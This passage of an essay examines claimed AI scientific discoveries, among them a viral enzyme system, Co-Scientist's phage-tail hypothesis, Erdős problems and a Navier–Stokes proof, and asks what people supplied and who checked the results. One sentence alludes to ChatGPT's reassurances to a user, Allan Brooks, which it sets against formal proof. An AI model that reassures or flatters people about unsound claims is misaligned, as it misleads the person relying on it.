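If μ is 0.3, α is 0.2, β is 0.5, ρ is 0.4 and the model is perfectly calibrated, about 4 to 15 per cent of its output should be new and true, with one to four falsehoods on the frontier for every discovery. A higher monofact rate raises both limits but does not improve the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods. Nobody knows the real values of α and β for a science, so the formula can't yet predict how much a given model will discover.

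The researchers tested the main prediction by training two small open models on data with different monofact rates. In materials science, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's structure, and had to name the exact formula. The correct answers had entered a public database only after the training data ended. A monofact here was a set of elements that appeared once in the training data. In genomics, a model had to find the single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given pattern of gene activity in three types of human cell. A monofact here was a sequence with no close relative in the training data.

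In both fields, models trained on more monofacts found more of the right answers. Giving a model more time to reason improved its results but did not remove the effect. The effect also remained when every training set contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, so variety did not explain it. Repeating the training data three or five times made the models less well calibrated and removed the effect, as the theory predicts. In a further test on materials, false answers also increased with the monofact rate.

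The experiments match the theory only loosely. In the theory, μ describes a natural sample of the world, but the researchers chose examples to reach a target rate. Their monofacts were rare groups of materials or sequences rather than single facts. Still, the results make it plausible that a model's ability to produce new answers depends partly on how many rare cases it was given.

These answers are discoveries of facts within known concepts. The models had to recover one recorded formula or change, and a different correct answer counted as a failure. The account also doesn't require understanding. A model could name the right material without being able to explain why its elements give it those properties, and the test didn't require an explanation.

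## Claimed AI discoveries and the human ideas behind them

The experiments in materials science and genomics had an answer key, and the researchers chose the training data themselves. When a company announces a discovery, outsiders usually have neither advantage. They may learn how many agents worked on the problem and for how long, but not how much the scientists already knew when they wrote the prompt. Five questions help to compare such claims:

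1. What did people supply?
2. Was the answer already in print or in the prompt?
3. Who picked the result out from everything else the system produced?
4. Who checked it?
5. Could the system repeat it without the human input?

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses. According to Scripps News, biologists at the company had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The search took 950 agents 21 hours and found 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic says it then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. It concluded that this was a new biological system and filed a report for people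 to review.

Anthropic's biologists analysed and tested the finding. They say it is a previously uncharacterised system in bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria, and that its structure resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. They don't yet know what it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspects it could be a new mechanism for editing genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says the results are very interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. So far, the agents have found a fact about some viruses, and whether it leads to a new concept depends on laboratory work that people still have to do.

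The prompt was broad, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it matters that the system had to judge what was interesting. But biologists already knew that repeats next to an unusual enzyme gene are worth investigating, because CRISPR has the same arrangement. The agent could have applied a known pattern to a new case. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior experts, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. Experts like these know what to ask for and which report to take seriously.

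Ten further runs of the search reportedly missed the pattern, although some models recognised it when researchers showed them the sequences. Recognising the pattern is easier than finding it because the researchers have already selected the sequences, and a question about one short stretch of DNA implies that it may contain something notable. An agent searching thousands of candidates has to choose where to look and when to stop. The ten failures suggest that the original success involved some luck, but they don't show how much. If every run had a one in four chance of finding the pattern, ten misses in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time.

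Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively and shared drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

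Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through training, but considers it more likely that people at Anthropic supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic has reportedly denied training on users' transcripts. No public evidence establishes what happened, and two groups can also reach the same result independently.

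The further runs also don't settle whether the model had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts. If it had, one might expect it to find the pattern more often, but it might have stored information about the system that didn't lead it to look for the pattern, much as a person can recognise a face without being able to call it to mind. A better test would be to show the sequences to a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. If that model recognised the pattern just as well, its recognition would not depend on his work. Repeating the search with a prompt from someone who knows nothing about CRISPR would help show how much the experts contributed.

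### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

A similar suspicion arose earlier about Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, which Google introduced in February 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it a question his team had worked on for years, which was how the same pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, got into so many different species of bacteria. cf-PICIs spread between bacteria inside a protein shell that they make themselves, but they need a tail from a phage to inject their DNA into a new cell, and a phage tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria. The answer matters for antibiotic resistance because mobile DNA like this can carry useful genes from one species to another.

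Penadés's team had found, but not yet published, that the shells can pick up tails from different phages. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked essentially the same hypothesis first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The system could get close to the answer without Penadés's unpublished files. In 2023 the team had published a paper whose title said that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to Co-Scientist. At the time of the paper, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

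Dropping a restriction can be a real advance, as it was in non-Euclidean geometry. But Co-Scientist may have ignored the restriction without noticing it, and its correct hypothesis would be the same either way. Someone could have asked the system why the researchers had not thought of the answer in 2023. If it had identified their assumption about the cell and explained what evidence would refute it, that would have been better evidence of understanding than the hypothesis.

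Penadés could check Co-Scientist's suggestion unusually well because the laboratory results already existed. He could also recognise the right answer at once, which most users can't do. One of its other hypotheses was new to his team, which began to investigate it. That hypothesis was a better test of whether Co-Scientist could contribute an idea, because nobody had an answer to compare it with.

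### Problems that Erdős left behind

Mathematical results can be checked without laboratory experiments. IO+ reports that in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study in which AI systems solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. The systems combined language models with Lean, a program that checked every proof.

Erdős made a large contribution by supplying the questions. A good problem specifies exactly what would count as an answer and often reflects a mathematician's sense of where something interesting may lie. Somebody also has to translate it into Lean correctly. After that, a system can generate many failed attempts without taking much of anyone's time, because Lean rejects them automatically. So Lean, rather than a person, largely picks out the result, at least for correctness. But the proof, or most of it, may already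 have been in an obscure paper, as it was for most of the meaningful solutions in the earlier screening of 700 Erdős problems.

Another Erdős problem, number 1196, shows what an expert can add to a machine's verdict. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. The problem concerns primitive sets A that contain only numbers above some large x, and asks whether

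Σ 1 / (a log a) ≤ 1 + o(1)

The sum runs over every number a in A, and o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced a solution. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a related conjecture of Erdős for his doctorate, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

Lean can't make that judgment. Lichtman knew which approaches people had tried and could see that this one was better, so his praise is some evidence that the solution contains an idea and isn't just a long calculation that happens to work. His praise doesn't show whether the model could also have seen that its proof was beautiful. If a system had produced ten correct proofs and ranked this one last, Lichtman would have had to do the most important part of the selection himself.

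### Navier–Stokes

The equations that Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes developed in the nineteenth century describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach a point where its speed grows without limit. On 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown is possible.

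The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the construction. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. The centre shrinks and speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth while the flow breaks down. If you choose a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, that force will normally become infinite as well.

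OpenAI says the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force on the fluid. Statements A and B, which say that a fluid without such a force always stays smooth, could still be true. The proof, as described, therefore answers the official question but doesn't settle whether a fluid can stop being smooth without an outside force.

The human contribution began on 1 September, when OpenAI says it heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved and decided to try its model on all the open ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a result about the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and that the company then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which had a proof after 88 hours. Another model needed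 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean.

A rumour that someone has solved a problem is valuable to a company even if it contains no mathematics, because it means a solution is probably within reach and worth paying for. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone had agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

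The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it learned that their result was about the forced Euler equations only after finishing its own proof, and it recognises their priority on that problem. Buckmaster believes the company, or perhaps its agents, knew much more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster also says the company offered to make him a co-author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival.

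Buckmaster describes his evidence as circumstantial. Both results involve an outside force, but the official problem suggests that route, so the similarity is weak evidence. To find out whether the agents depended on his work, OpenAI would have to let independent researchers search the agents' roughly 2.7 million messages and the model's training data for his ideas. A new run by a model with no access to his conversations or the published proofs would also help, though it would be expensive.

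The Lean code compiled, and by 22 September mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct, according to Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. To award the prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. Mathematicians had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript by that date. Gómez-Serrano said that it did not show which parts were important and which were routine, and that it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

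### A theory of quantum gravity

The case closest to the essay on newcomers in science is a physics preprint from November 2026, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, developed the theory with a great deal of help from GPT-6 Astra.

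The model started from a seed idea much richer than an eleven-word prompt. In 2018 Chandrasekaran, Éanna Flanagan and Kartik Prabhu published work on the symmetries of gravity at null boundaries, which are surfaces that light rays trace out. In 2022 Chandrasekaran and three colleagues, including Edward Witten, described an algebra of the quantities that an observer can measure in an expanding universe. The preprint combines these two subjects and cites a large literature on them.

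The construction begins with a causal diamond, the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. Its boundary is made of two cones of light rays. Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on those cones, so Chandrasekaran first solves these constraints, then turns only the quantities that remain free to vary into quantum operators. He builds larger regions by joining diamonds and summing over the possible states on the boundary between them.

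One advertised result is a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, where the usual method gives infinity. The usual method expands the answer in powers of Newton's constant G before adding everything up. A simple integral, which isn't from the preprint, shows why the order can matter:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + Gx)] = log[(1 + G) / G]

For G = 0.01 this is about 4.6. But expanding in G first gives ∫ dx/x as the leading term, which is infinite. So a finite result is possible, but a physicist still has to show that the sum that produced it describes gravity.

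Another result concerns the entropy of a black hole with horizon area A, which for a large black hole should be

S = A/(4Għ) + c × log[A/(4Għ)]

At fixed mass, Chandrasekaran finds c = 106/45, which agrees with a value that the physicist Ashoke Sen obtained by another method. The distinctive number comes from a standard calculation of how gravitons fluctuate around a black hole. An integral over horizon areas adds 1/2 to it, which makes 257/90, and the change from area to mass subtracts 1/2 again. Chandrasekaran does have to show that the corner where the cones meet contributes the right multiple, so the check could have failed. The agreement seems to show that the new framework is compatible with the old calculation, which is weaker than predicting the number independently.

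Chandrasekaran is the paper's only author. He writes in the acknowledgements that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" in back-and-forth collaboration with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens of computing that OpenAI paid for. He doesn't say there which calculations these were, or who thought of the gravitational "clock" on which the argument about black holes depends. At three quarters of a word per token, 400 million tokens is about 300 million words, which would take 20,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. He can't have read most of this, although the total probably includes text that the model processed repeatedly.

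Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports how the OpenAI researcher described his method in October, when discussing a different project. The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and review arguments. If he worked on the quantum gravity preprint in the same way, the central idea was probably his. But 400 million tokens of calculation can change an idea considerably, so it would be a guess to say that the model only amplified it.

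Experts' first reactions were mostly unfavourable. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the preprint does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also had Claude review it, and the model listed more than ten problems. The list is useful if a physicist confirms the problems, but its length means little unless Claude would find fewer in a sound paper. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory, which is a reason to examine his arguments as well as his verdict.

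The Russian article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises another critic's specific objections. In general relativity, physical laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that the preprint introduces this requirement as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all the axioms, and that it doesn't establish that the quantum behaviour follows uniquely from the way Chandrasekaran solves the classical restrictions. These objections are the most useful of the early criticisms because readers can check them against the text and Chandrasekaran can answer them. According to Xataka, the limitations acknowledged in the preprint include that it leaves out matter, offers nothing to measure and relies on a heuristic step in its argument for the existence of states inside the diamond.

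The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit dismissed the preprint as "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. Some news reports also quote him as calling it a publicity stunt, but in that post the phrase refers to OpenAI's claims about another problem. When a reader objected that the introduction explains its ideas clearly, Woit replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. That track record is a good reason to start with low confidence in the preprint, but Woit didn't identify a mistake in it and saw no reason to spend time looking for one.

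The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more patient. According to Rzeczpospolita, he thinks the preprint contains work that would once have taken years, and that both the excitement and the hostility would have been milder before AI. He calls it an interesting project and wants to see where it goes. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objects that the preprint overlaps with many published ideas and makes no testable predictions.

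Two tests could help separate Chandrasekaran's programme from the model's contribution. The first is to give GPT-6 Astra the general problem of quantum gravity without the null cones, the clock or any of his assumptions. If the model went straight to the same construction, he would deserve less of the credit. The second is to give his plan to a physicist with a similar background and no AI. If the physicist could produce the same theory, only more slowly, the model mainly saved time.

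### The cases compared

| Case | What people supplied | What was already available | Who picked it out | Who checked it | Repeated without the human input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme system | A database, a broad prompt and expert supervision | Unpublished work that Mestre says is the same | An agent, then Anthropic's biologists | Anthropic's biologists, who don't yet know its function | Ten further runs with human input reportedly missed it |
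| Co-Scientist | The question and the 2023 paper | The main pieces, in print | The system's ranking, then Penadés | His team's earlier experiments | No known attempt |
| Nine Erdős problems | The problems | Possibly related proofs | Lean, for correctness | Lean | Not possible without a stated problem |
| Navier–Stokes | The problem, a rumour and the budget | Related work by Buckmaster and Alpöge | The agents and Lean | Lean, with mathematicians still studying the text in September | No known attempt |
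| Quantum gravity | A research programme, assumptions and judgment | Much of the framework | Chandrasekaran | No completed independent review | No known attempt |

The results with the strongest checks answer the questions that people had stated most exactly, because a program can check an answer only if someone has specified what counts as one. But a new concept often changes the question, as oxygen did for chemists, and then no such specification exists in advance. Automatic checking therefore works best where the system has the least room to contribute a question of its own.

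### What a formal proof leaves open

A Lean-verified proof is far better evidence than ChatGPT's reassurances to Allan Brooks, but people can still disagree about whether the formal statement matches the claim they cared about.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had proved that a pure form of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists. This is part of another Millennium problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and that OpenAI had not established them. Recompiling the code can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of it.

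Lean also doesn't test for understanding. It would still accept the Navier–Stokes proof if someone added a thousand correct but irrelevant steps, and it doesn't identify the step on which the rest depends. Wilkenfeld's fellow student, who memorised a proof line by line, would have passed too. The agents may have had a clear strategy that their manuscript doesn't convey, or they may have combined many partial results without one. To find out, a mathematician could ask the system for the main idea on one page, and then ask where the argument would fail if the force were zero. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that the human understanding behind the problem mattered as well as the answer. People may still gain that understanding by working through the proof, but then they will have done much of the explaining themselves.

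A valid proof also does not show where its ideas came from. The same file would compile whether the agents worked everything out themselves, they took the key step from Buckmaster's conversations, or a person wrote it. Credit depends on the history of the work, and the best evidence of that history is a record of prompts, drafts and decisions that outsiders can inspect.

Even a short statement of who did what can help readers separate human ideas from a model's work. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes one by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, about another physics paper produced with GPT-6 Astra. Craig writes that he proposed a strategy for extending an earlier result by the physicist Martin Lüscher. He revised it over several rounds with the model and outside experts until they reached a proof, with the model leading the work. He then extensively rewrote the proof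 and wrote other sections himself. The model also carried out tests that he and his colleagues proposed, including Lean verification. Readers can't verify all of this, but they can tell that people supplied the problem and the first strategy and that the model produced much of the proof.
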